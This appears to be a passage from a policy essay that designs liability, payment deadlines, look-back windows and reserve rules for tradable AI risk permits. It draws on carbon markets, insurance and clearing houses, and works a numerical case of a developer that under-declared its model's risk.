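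The regulator could also raise contributions for developers that have made past errors. If A normally contributes 3 percent of its 300 permits, or nine a year, the regulator could triple this for five years after a large revision. A would contribute 90 extra permits, which is a real penalty but far less than the 300 it was short. As with the charge for missing permits, the increase should be smaller for errors that the developer reports itself. The regulator could also lower contributions for precautions that an inspector can check, as California does with its lower wildfire rate. For example, a developer might contribute less if it gave outsiders full access for testing.

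Friedman expects shared liability to make developers watch each other, and the nuclear industry offers some evidence for this. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American operators inspect each other's plants and share good practice. An operator must belong to the institute to join the industry's mutual insurer, which is owned by the operators it insures. When one company ignored repeated warnings, the institute told the company's board and the government's nuclear regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

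AI developers may be less willing to do this. Nuclear operators traditionally sold electricity in separate regions, so they lost little by helping each other, while A and B compete for the same customers. A nuclear accident is also obvious, whereas developers have to cover a permit shortfall only if someone discovers it. Reporting a flaw in A's model could cost B 39 million dollars for its share of the missing permits. That is much less than under buyer liability, but every other developer would also have a reason to keep quiet. Whoever reports the flaw should therefore be exempt from contributing. Friedman also suggests an exemption from competition law, so that rivals can agree on safety practices.

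A specialised insurer might monitor risk better than developers do. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance can reduce harm if the insurer's inspections, pricing and conditions prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. For frontier AI, Trout favours a single insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual, and thinks that creating one would require making cover compulsory by law. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but acknowledges cases where insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged them to hide information. A compulsory mutual would not need to win customers, though its members could still agree to keep contributions low.

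Developers that hide evidence need separate treatment. If A hid evidence, the regulator should still cancel 300 permits from the reserve, or as many as it holds, then recover them from A in addition to the penalty for concealment. An insurer can refuse to pay a customer who lied, but refusing to cover A's shortfall would hurt the public, because cancelling the permits protects everyone else. If the regulator had to wait until the dispute over what A knew was settled, the risk would stay above the cap in the meantime.

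## Setting payment deadlines and the end of liability

A reserve can cover Developer A's shortfall as soon as the expert panel confirms it, but the regulator still needs to set a deadline for A to supply its 300 permits and a final date after which nobody can reopen A's declaration. Without that final date, A's lenders and potential buyers of the company will never know what it owes.

### From the final figure to the deadline

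A factory can't know its emissions for a year until the year is over. Carbon markets therefore leave a gap, called reconciliation, between the emissions report and the surrender date so that firms with too few permits can buy from firms with too many.

In California, a firm surrenders permits for 30 percent of its emissions each year and for the rest after the compliance period ends. CARB's *Preparing for the Full Compliance Period Compliance Obligation* gives the example of a firm that emitted 100,000 tonnes a year from 2021 to 2023. It surrendered 30,000 permits in both 2022 and 2023, and the remaining 240,000 in November 2024. The delay gives a firm time to install cleaner equipment or wait for permit prices to fall, and lets it cover most of its first year's emissions with permits issued for the third year. But if the firm in the example had closed in early 2024, CARB would have collected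 permits for only a fifth of its emissions from those three years.

Each year's deadline is tighter. CARB required verified reports of 2025 emissions by August 10, 2026, and set the surrender deadline at November 2, twelve weeks later. Firms see their official bill only around early October, so they have about four weeks to check it and buy what they lack. The charge for missing the deadline is still four permits for each one missing. (CARB uses "true-up" for something else, an adjustment to a firm's free allowances once it knows the firm's actual output.)

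EU firms must cover all of a year's emissions at once, but they have longer to do it. According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, they submit a verified report by March 31 and surrender allowances by September 30. That gives them six months to raise the money and buy allowances. The gap was one month until an amended directive moved the surrender deadline, according to DEHSt's *European emissions trading* (2024).

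Under the Kyoto Protocol, countries had 100 days to buy permits from each other after expert reviewers finished checking every country's figures, according to the UN climate secretariat's (UNFCCC) *Additional period for fulfilling commitments (“true-up period”)*. For emissions from 2013 to 2020, the 100 days ran from June 1 to September 9, 2023. From July 30, the secretariat published each country's emissions and permits every four weeks, so a country short of permits could see who had a surplus.

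Kyoto's 100-day deadline was hardly tested, because permits were plentiful. UNFCCC's *Developed Countries Enter Final Phase of Kyoto Protocol 1st Period* (2015) reported that countries had collectively beaten their first targets by a large margin. The reviews were also slow, finishing almost two and a half years after the second period ended.

Still, Kyoto's starting point suits risk permits best. A can't know how many permits to buy until the panel has finished, and counting from then gives every developer the same time to surrender them, which California's rule for under-reporting doesn't. However, A could drag out the review. In its 2024 version, the California Code of Regulations' *Timely Surrender of Compliance Instruments by a Covered Entity* addresses this problem by having CARB assign a figure to any firm that doesn't get its report verified in time. The panel should likewise be able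 to set a provisional figure if A is slow to hand over test results.

### An experiment with last-minute trading

In *Emissions variability in tradable permit markets with imperfect enforcement and banking*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested what happens when firms discover at the last minute that they have the wrong number of permits. They ran 16 sessions with eight students each. In every round, each student had to account for ten units of pollution, either by paying to cut them or by holding permits. The eight students had 32 permits between them.

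The students first traded for three minutes and chose how much to cut their emissions. Then a random shock changed each student's cuts by up to two units in either direction, and they had two more minutes to trade. Finally they reported their emissions, knowing that an inspector would check some of the reports. In half the sessions they could bank unused permits for later rounds. In half, the shocks changed everyone's cuts in the same direction.

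The table shows how much the average price moved after the shock. In theory, permits should have started at about 90.

| | Banking allowed | No banking |
|---|---|---|
| Separate shocks | 6.2 | 17.6 |
| Shocks in the same direction | 10.5 | 27.6 |

Letting students bank permits made prices much steadier. Students who could bank kept a few spare permits in case of a bad shock, and didn't have to sell them off at the end of a round. Shared shocks seem to have made price swings larger, but with only four sessions of each kind, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

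Banking also made students about 11 percentage points less likely to comply. Average emissions exceeded the target in all eight sessions with banking but in only four of the eight without. Cason and Gangadharan found the lower compliance puzzling, since students could cheat just as easily without banking. They suggest that under-reporting seemed more rewarding when the permits it saved would keep their value.

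The result on cheating probably matters less for risk permits, because the students reported their own emissions under weak enforcement, whereas A can't choose its own figure once the panel has set one. Students with clean records faced a 30 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 60 per unit, so cheating was profitable at normal prices.

The result on prices is more worrying. If each year has a separate limit on risk, developers can't bank permits, and their market will resemble the half of the experiment without banking, where prices were unstable. The shocks could also be far larger than the students faced. Theirs were at most a fifth of what they had to cover, while A's obligation has quadrupled. If the budget is cumulative, the regulator could allow some banking. Cason and Gangadharan mention a scheme in the eastern United States that counted extra banked permits at half their value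 once the bank exceeded 10 percent of the year's total.

A final round of trading also can't help if one discovery leaves every developer short of permits, unless the deadline is late enough for them to use the next year's supply.

### Restrict the model first, collect the permits later

Suppose A has 30 days to surrender 300 permits. Every seller knows when A must buy, and if other developers have the same flaw and the same deadline, A will have to bid against them. With a year to surrender the permits, A could buy gradually, but its model would go on creating risk that no permits cover, and A might go bankrupt before it surrendered them.

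How much this matters depends on the size of the revision. The table shows the extra risk, in millionths, that a model with a declared risk of 100 creates while the regulator waits.

| Revised yearly risk | One day | Two weeks | 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.8 | 12 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 35 | 247 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 380 | 2,712 |

A's own model, in the first row, could run for 100 days on a reserve of 90 permits. In the same 100 days, the model in the last row would use up more than two and a half years' worth of the whole market's risk.

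The regulator has to order the withdrawal of that last model, because no payment can make up for leaving it in use. The model would need 10,000 permits a year and the regulator issues only 1,000, so A couldn't buy enough at any price. A promise to surrender them over the next decade would be worthless if the catastrophe came first. A fine wouldn't help, since a rich company might pay it and carry on. A permit entitles its holder to part of a total risk that the regulator has accepted, and this model's risk is ten times that total.

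For smaller revisions, the regulator could let the model run only as long as the reserve can cover the extra risk. If the regulator can set aside $B$ permits, the declared risk is $r$ and the revised risk is $r'$, the time limit in days is

$$T = \frac{365 \times B}{r' - r}$$

With 90 permits set aside, A would have about 110 days at a revised risk of 400, 37 days at 1,000 and 3 days at 10,000. If it hadn't surrendered enough permits by then to cover the model's continued use, it would have to withdraw the model or make it safer. Each developer would have less time if others were also drawing on the reserve.

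The permits that A owes for past months are less urgent. Collecting them sooner doesn't make anyone safer, and the only reason to hurry is that A might become unable to afford them. A should therefore provide security for that debt within days of the finding, but could have 100 days to surrender the permits, or until the regulator issues the next year's supply if too few are for sale.

An interim restriction, by contrast, may have to begin before the panel has reached a finding. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model. On the evening of June 12, the day of the government's order, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that sent the model a greeting every minute. The model replied as usual at 6:57 pm Pacific time, but at 6:59 it was unavailable, and he got an error message with instructions to use an older model, Claude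 Opus 4.8.

The recall took much longer to undo. Anthropic restored the related model Mythos 5 to some American organisations after the government approved this on June 26. It restored Fable 5 to everyone on July 1. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* quotes the company's complaint that a narrow flaw shouldn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic thought that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

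That is a fair objection to restrictions with a low threshold and no end date. An interim order should therefore lapse after, say, 14 days unless the panel finds that the evidence is probably sound. It should also be as narrow as the danger allows. If the danger is misuse by customers, the developer might block certain requests, admit only vetted customers or send everyone else to an older model. If the model itself might act against its developer's intentions, having fewer customers may not reduce the risk much, and the regulator may have to suspend the model completely.

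The regulator can't rely on the notice developers normally give before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for its main models, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days. At a revised risk of 400, six months would add 150 in a million beyond what A declared. OpenAI already makes an exception for safety concerns, which a permit law should make compulsory.

### Models that retire before the bill arrives

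A three-year compliance period makes little difference to a power station that runs for decades, but AI models don't last nearly as long. The retirement dates below come from the two companies' own lists and apply to their platforms for software developers.

| Model | Released | Retirement date | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
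| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 months |

Anthropic released and retired Opus 4.1 within a single California compliance period. On that timetable, it would have owed 30 percent of the model's permits for 2025 in November 2026, three months after retiring the model, and the rest a year later. Even under the EU's rule, the first deadline would have fallen eight weeks after the model's retirement. Such obligations might still deter a developer from understating a model's risk, but they fall due too late to persuade it to withdraw the model.

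A regulator can collect risk permits for the coming year before a developer deploys its model, because a declared risk is a forecast. Carbon markets collect permits at the end of the year because they charge for measured emissions. Collecting risk permits in advance leaves only revisions to settle later, so a compliance period of one year seems about right. A three-year period would let developers take most of the risk in the first year against permits issued for the third.

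A model can still pose a risk after its listed retirement date. OpenAI sometimes lets customers buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, and Anthropic notes that cloud companies such as Amazon can set their own retirement dates for its models. A should owe permits until nobody can use the model anywhere.

### When to close an old declaration

A look-back window is the period in which the regulator can reopen a past declaration. A short window gives everyone certainty, but errors that take longer to discover go uncorrected. California can reopen firms' own reports for eight years, while buyers of offset credits can be free of liability after as little as three.

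Some errors take a long time to discover. Anthropic took 11 months to notice that its biological-weapon filters were off for contractors, and another four to change the official risk rating. Outsiders would probably have needed longer.

Suppose each year reveals half of the errors that are still hidden. A one-year window would cover 50 percent of them, a three-year window 87.5 percent and an eight-year window 99.6 percent. Extending the window from three years to eight adds only 12 percentage points, and the real gain may be smaller because people stop testing a model once it is retired.

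A long window creates uncertainty for whoever is liable. An eight-year window would leave B's accounts uncertain for eight years if B had to replace A's permits, but if B's permits stay valid, the uncertainty falls on A and affects its lenders and insurers. A developer that wants to sell itself may also have to accept a lower price because of debts that never materialise. Three years from the end of the compliance period seems a reasonable compromise for honest errors. The window should stop running when the panel opens an investigation, so that A gains nothing by stalling.

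Liability for concealed risks should have no time limit. Otherwise a developer could escape it by hiding a damaging test result for three years. American tax law similarly gives the government three years, normally, to demand more tax, but lets it reopen a fraudulent return at any time. The government also has six years if a taxpayer leaves out more than a quarter of its income, even by mistake. A similar extension would work poorly for risk permits. Honest estimates of AI risk can differ severalfold, so the extension would apply to a large share of revisions and make the three-year limit almost meaningless.

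To reopen an old declaration, the regulator should have to show that the developer had a relevant result, was required to report it and didn't. It can show this only if the evidence survives. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to a model when it retires, although the company has committed to preserving the weights for the long term. A permit law should require every developer to keep the weights, test records and safeguard settings secure until the window closes, and to let the panel run new tests on the old model.

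The window should limit only charges for past use. If a model is still in use after four years and turns out to be dangerous, its developer must surrender permits for the higher risk from then on or withdraw the model.

### Releasing sold permits in stages

The one-in-four deposit suggested earlier would keep 50 of A's 200 spare permits out of use until the window closes. A could still agree straight away to sell those 50 to B, with B paying only when it receives them. If the regulator has to cancel them in the meantime, the loss falls on A.

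This works easily under a cumulative budget, but if each year has its own limit, a 2027 permit can't be used in 2030. The regulator would have to exchange it for a 2030 permit without letting that year's risk exceed 1,000. This is possible if sales are steady. For the first three years, developers have 50 fewer permits to use each year. From the fourth year, the 50 permits that come out replace the 50 that go in, so developers can use the full 1,000 again. If the regulator has cancelled A's 50, the market is 50 short in the year they would have come out, which makes up for part of A's error.

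At an interest rate of 10 percent, a million dollars in three years is worth about 750,000 today, so holding back 50 permits for three years costs A about 12 million dollars, or 6 percent of the value of the sale. A one-year hold costs about 4.5 million. Both are less than the 20 million A would lose in the earlier example if buyers were liable and thought one declaration in ten was badly wrong. But the held permits cover only a sixth of A's shortfall.

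If half the remaining hidden errors emerge each year, as many emerge in the first year as in all later years combined. The regulator could therefore release half the permits after one year and the rest after three. It could release them sooner if a different team, with full access to the model, repeated the assessment and reached the same figure. This would give A a reason to invite scrutiny it might otherwise avoid.

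## Setting an order of payers: a worked case

A permit law can draw missing permits first from the developer, then from the buyers of its permits, then from a common reserve, with each covering what the one before it couldn't. In this case, Developer A is 300 permits short. This section covers how many permits each source could supply alone and what changes when the regulator draws on them in turn.

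To keep the sums simple, suppose the regulator has promised a cumulative limit, so it doesn't replace permits taken from next year's supply to cover a shortfall. The panel raises A's assessed risk from 100 to 400 on the last day of the year, and A withdraws its model at once.

### Each rule on its own

If A pays, it buys 300 of next year's 1,000 permits, which leaves 700 for the other developers. At 1 million dollars each, they would want 900. Suppose they want 40 fewer for every 100,000 dollars added to the price. The price then has to rise to 1.5 million, so A pays 450 million dollars, and its rivals pay 350 million more than they would have for the 700 permits they still use. If the regulator auctions permits, the government collects that money. If it gives them away, developers with spare permits gain at the expense of those without. So A's rivals bear part of the cost even when A buys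 all 300 permits itself.

If B pays, it replaces the 200 permits it bought, and A still owes 100.

Suppose the regulator accepts a total risk of 1,050 in a million, issues 1,000 permits and holds the other 50 in reserve. Cancelling those 50 reduces the shortfall from 300 permits to 250. If nobody surrenders or cancels any permits, only 1,000 permits have been used for a risk of 1,300 in a million, and the full shortfall of 300 remains.

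| Who pays | Left uncovered | What A had reason to do beforehand | What B had reason to do beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, if A can pay | Estimate carefully, but avoid optional tests | Buy the cheapest permits |
| B | 100, unless A pays the rest | Sell spare permits before any bad news | Check A before buying, then keep quiet about flaws |
| Reserve of 50 | 250 | Declare a low figure, since others share the cost | Buy the cheapest permits |
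| Nobody | 300 | Declare the lowest figure it can defend | Buy the cheapest permits |

### When A has nothing left

Now suppose A goes bankrupt with no assets. Before deployment, it had posted a bond, a bank's promise to pay 100 million dollars if A couldn't. The regulator charges the payers in this order:

| Step | Permits | Where they come from | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's bond | 100 | Bought from next year's issue | 200 |
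| The reserve | 50 | Held back this year | 150 |
| Buyers, for up to half of what they bought | 100 | Bought from next year's issue | 50 |
| The regulator | 50 | Withheld from next year's issue | 0 |

Developers can use 750 permits next year. Adding this year's 1,300 gives 2,050, which equals the 2,000 permits issued over the two years plus the 50 in the reserve. Refilling the reserve would take 50 of next year's permits and leave 700 for use, the same as when A covered everything.

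The regulator could have covered all 300 permits by withholding them. The earlier steps only determine who loses money, and therefore who had a reason to be careful.

The shares in this sequence are illustrative. If $S$ is the shortfall, $D$ the permits the bond can buy, $R$ the reserve, $N$ the permits that buyers bought from A and $c$ the fraction they must replace, the regulator has to withhold

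$$W = \max(0,\ S - D - R - cN)$$

| Change to the example | Bond | Reserve | Buyers | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| The permit price doubles before the bank pays | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| An earlier claim has emptied the reserve | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Buyers must replace everything if necessary | 100 | 50 | 150 | 0 |
| Buyers owe nothing | 100 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
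| A posted no bond | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| The revised risk is 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 650 |

The fifth row shows what happens if permits B bought before any warning stay valid. In the last row, only 150 of next year's permits would be left for the whole market, so the regulator would have to spread the 650 over several years.

### Withholding next year's permits

California has faced the same problem with a gas power plant. The Climate Litigation Database's *In re La Paloma Generating Co* describes a bankruptcy ruling that the plant's new owner did not inherit its bankrupt predecessor's permit debt. A federal court dismissed the state's appeal in July 2018. That November, according to Carbon Pulse's *California to retire 4.3 mln carbon units for La Paloma* (2018), the state planned to retire 4.3 million allowances from future years to cover the plant's emissions, which first required amending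 its regulation. CARB also changed the rules to make clear that a new owner is responsible for the previous owner's debt.

California has withheld or retired permits for other reasons too. No company surrenders allowances for part of the emissions from some imported electricity. CARB's *EIM Outstanding Emissions* explains that until March 2019 the agency covered these emissions by retiring allowances that had gone unsold at auction for over two years. Since then, it has taken allowances from the free allocations of utilities that buy electricity in the Energy Imbalance Market (EIM). This puts the burden on the companies involved, whereas retiring allowances that nobody had wanted burdened no one. The legislature has now told CARB to retire one allowance for every offset credit that companies use, and IEMAC (2026), the state's committee of market advisers, recommends adopting the staff's plan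 for doing so.

A risk-permit regulator is unlikely to have many unsold permits, so it would have to choose between auctioning fewer, which hurts developers that need to buy, and shrinking every free allocation in proportion, which spreads the loss more evenly. It should choose before any shortfall occurs, because afterwards every developer will know which method costs it less.

### Should buyers pay before the reserve?

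In A's case, it makes no difference whether the reserve or the buyers come first, because the shortfall is large enough to use up both. The order matters only when the shortfall is more than the bond can cover but less than the bond, reserve and buyers can cover together, which here means between 100 and 250 permits.

| Shortfall | Buyers replace, if the reserve pays first | If buyers pay first | If half the reserve pays before buyers and half after |
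|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| 250 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Clearing houses, which guarantee trades on financial markets, have long argued about a similar question. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Skin in the Game* (2015) describes the usual order of payment when a member defaults. The clearing house first uses the defaulter's own collateral and contributions, then some of its own capital, then a fund that the surviving members paid into. If that isn't enough, it can demand more from the survivors.

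A payer's incentive to prevent losses depends on how much it has at stake and how much others will pay before it does. This is the best argument for charging buyers first. If B knows that a large reserve will pay first, it has little reason to ask questions about A. Developers who never traded with A would also have to refill the reserve, even though B chose to deal with A and they did not. And if small errors drain the reserve, it will be empty when a developer that sold nothing goes bankrupt and there are no buyers to charge.

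But the Reserve Bank of Australia also argues that whoever is best placed to control a risk should have the greatest incentive to do so. In December 2013, a member of the Korean exchange KRX defaulted, and under the exchange's rules the surviving members' contributions covered what the defaulter's collateral couldn't. The Korean authorities then sought to change the law so that the exchange's own capital would be used before those contributions, because the exchange set the safeguards. B can refuse to buy from A, but it doesn't choose A's tests or see most of the results, and moving B up the order won't give it that information.

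Using the reserve first also has practical advantages. Small errors wouldn't affect buyers, so a newcomer's permits would be easier to sell. In the example, B would lose nothing unless A's revised risk exceeded 250. The regulator can also cancel reserve permits the same day, while buyers need time to find replacements.

In *One for my baby (and one more for the road)*, Lewis and McPartland propose that a clearing house put in capital twice, once before its members' contributions and once after. The last column of the table applies the same idea to the reserve. This shields buyers from the smallest errors and keeps some permits for large ones, but the benefit is small with a reserve of only 50.

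American fuel-credit rules make buyers second in line to replace bad credits and have no common reserve. eCFR's *Replacement requirements for invalidly generated RINs* normally gives the producer of a suspect credit 30 days to retire it, replace it or show that it is valid. If the producer doesn't act, the credit's owner has 60 days from EPA's notice to make up for it. For a few years, EPA excused buyers from replacing certain audited credits that proved bad, up to two percent of their annual obligation. On the same terms, B could leave four of its 200 permits unreplaced. Nobody else replaced the excused credits, so the exemption protected buyers but undermined the programme's target.

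The Paris Agreement's carbon credit mechanism separates who covers a loss first from who ultimately bears it. UNFCCC's *Options for implementing the provisions in paragraph 62* explains that if a project loses stored carbon, the registry always cancels credits from a common pool. If the loss was avoidable, the project's operators must then refill the pool. UNFCCC's *Addressing non-permanence and reversals in mechanism methodologies* defines an avoidable loss as one caused by factors the operators could influence or control.

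A permit law could likewise take permits from the reserve first, but the definition of "avoidable" wouldn't carry over well. A developer can influence almost every error in its estimate to some degree, because it can nearly always run another test. Only a change in the outside world would clearly count as unavoidable.

On balance, the reserve should pay before buyers who bought in good faith before any warning. A buyer that bought during an investigation, or knew about the flaw, should pay before the reserve and for everything it bought. If the law charges innocent buyers, capping their share at half makes the loss easier to insure. The UNFCCC panel notes that insurers avoid covering losses a project could have prevented, and suggests that buyers might hold the insurance instead, which could reduce the temptation to be careless.

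### First stress case: every estimate rises

Suppose a new test reveals a real flaw in every model and doubles every estimate. The year's risk was then 2,000 in a million, but developers surrendered only enough permits to cover 1,000 in a million. They are 1,000 permits short: A is short 100, B 200 and everyone else 700. If every developer had posted a bond on A's terms, with 1 million dollars for each permit it surrendered, the bonds would total 1 billion dollars, enough to buy all the missing permits at the old price.

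But the regulator will issue only 1,000 permits next year, and developers would need 2,000 to keep using the same models. The sequence therefore fails at the first step, even if every developer is solvent and every bank pays. There would be bids for 3,000 permits and hardly any sellers, and the price would rise until most bidders gave up. Making B cover A's mistake wouldn't help, because B can't find permits for its own. The reserve covers 5 percent of the shortfall, and if the regulator withheld the other 950 permits from next year's issue, only 50 would be left for all the models in the market.

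EPA acknowledges that refiners who used invalid fuel credits may not find enough replacements. It lets them carry a deficit into the next year, when they must make it up. That helps if next year's supply is normal, but in this case next year's supply is worse.

The regulator needs a different procedure for this case, perhaps one that begins whenever confirmed shortfalls exceed a third of next year's issue. The regulator would first order developers to cut the risk from models still in use, then collect the old debt slowly. If it collected 100 permits a year for nearly ten years, 900 would be left to use each year, and developers would have to cut their risk from 2,000 to 900.

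Clearing houses offer little help in choosing who should bear these cuts. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) finds that researchers have studied the earlier stages in detail, but haven't systematically analysed how best to allocate losses once the money set aside runs out. It notes that the derivatives industry's trade association favours charging the remaining losses to members who profited while the clearing house was closing the defaulter's positions. The equivalent here would be to cancel some of the permits that developers had saved from earlier years, because the discovery has just made those permits more valuable. But this would punish the developers that had prepared best, and few would save permits again.

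The bonds might not pay either. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three companies' models account for over 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could cause losses across many deployments at once. They advise insurers to exclude such losses where they are currently uninsurable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) predicts that such exclusions, or caps on total payouts, will appear before any government guarantee, because no disaster has yet forced governments to act. A bond that excludes industry-wide flaws would cover an isolated mistake by A but not this one.

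### Second stress case: A hid the evidence

Suppose A ran a test in March that measured its risk at 400, hid the result, and sold its 200 spare permits in April. A went bankrupt the next year, and a former employee revealed the result the year after that.

For two years, nobody has found a shortfall, so the sequence can't start. The regulator would see a declared risk of 100, 100 permits surrendered and an ordinary sale. The only sign of trouble might be a registered test without a result. The quick sale proves little, since honest developers sell early too, but it leaves A with less to lose. The UNFCCC panel similarly worries that projects will transfer their credits soon after receiving them and later claim that they can't refill the pool.

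After the employee comes forward, the bond is the weak point. The insurer may refuse to cover fraud, or the bond may have expired, since the UNFCCC panel finds that insurance contracts usually run for a year, sometimes a few, and don't always guarantee renewal. If the insurer doesn't pay, the reserve supplies 50 permits, buyers supply 100, and the regulator withholds 150, which spreads half of the burden of A's fraud across the whole market. The law should require bonds that pay the regulator on demand, whatever A did, and leave the insurer to pursue A. The bonds should also last until the look-back window closes. Liability for fraud would still have no time limit, but no bond would back it after that.

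B's treatment depends on what it knew. J. J. Keller's *Affirmative defenses*, a reprint of the American fuel-credit rules, lists what users of certain audited credits must prove to escape a penalty. Among other things, they must show that they didn't know or have reason to know the credits were invalid, didn't cause the problem, and had no financial interest in the producer. The last condition would matter a great deal in AI. For example, Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it couldn't use this defence if it bought Anthropic's spare permits.

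### Checks for a reviewer

Anyone reviewing a proposed rule can test it with a small example like this one.

1. Add up the permits at each step and ask where they come from. If the same 50 permits appear both in the reserve and in next year's issue, the rule doesn't cover the shortfall.
2. Repeat the sum with the permit price doubled. Any step that promises money will supply half as many permits.
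3. Let the largest developer fail. Clearing houses must hold enough to survive the default of their biggest member in extreme but plausible conditions, and some must be able to survive two defaults. A sequence that works only for small developers will fail when most is at stake.
4. Look for ways to end the debt. IATP, an American policy institute, criticised UN draft rules on lost carbon because, on its reading, a project could end its obligations simply by declaring insolvency.
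5. Find out who stands behind each bond. Trout warns that if developers may insure themselves through companies they wholly own, the largest will simply do that. Such a bond could fail along with the developer.
6. Ask what each firm gains by reporting a flaw, both before and after it trades. B's answer changes on the day it buys A's permits.
7. Check that every step has a deadline and that the next one starts automatically. Otherwise A's insurer can hold up everyone else by disputing the claim.
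8. Check that the regulator already has the power to withhold permits. If it has to change the rules first, as California did, every developer will have a reason to lobby against the change.
9. Reverse the finding. Suppose the panel later lowers A's risk from 400 to 200. The shortfall was then only 100, which the bond covered, so the regulator should issue the 50 permits it withheld, return 100 to the buyers and put 50 back in the reserve.
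10. Ask who gets any money recovered from A's bankruptcy. If the rule doesn't settle this, the bank, the buyers and the regulator will all claim it.
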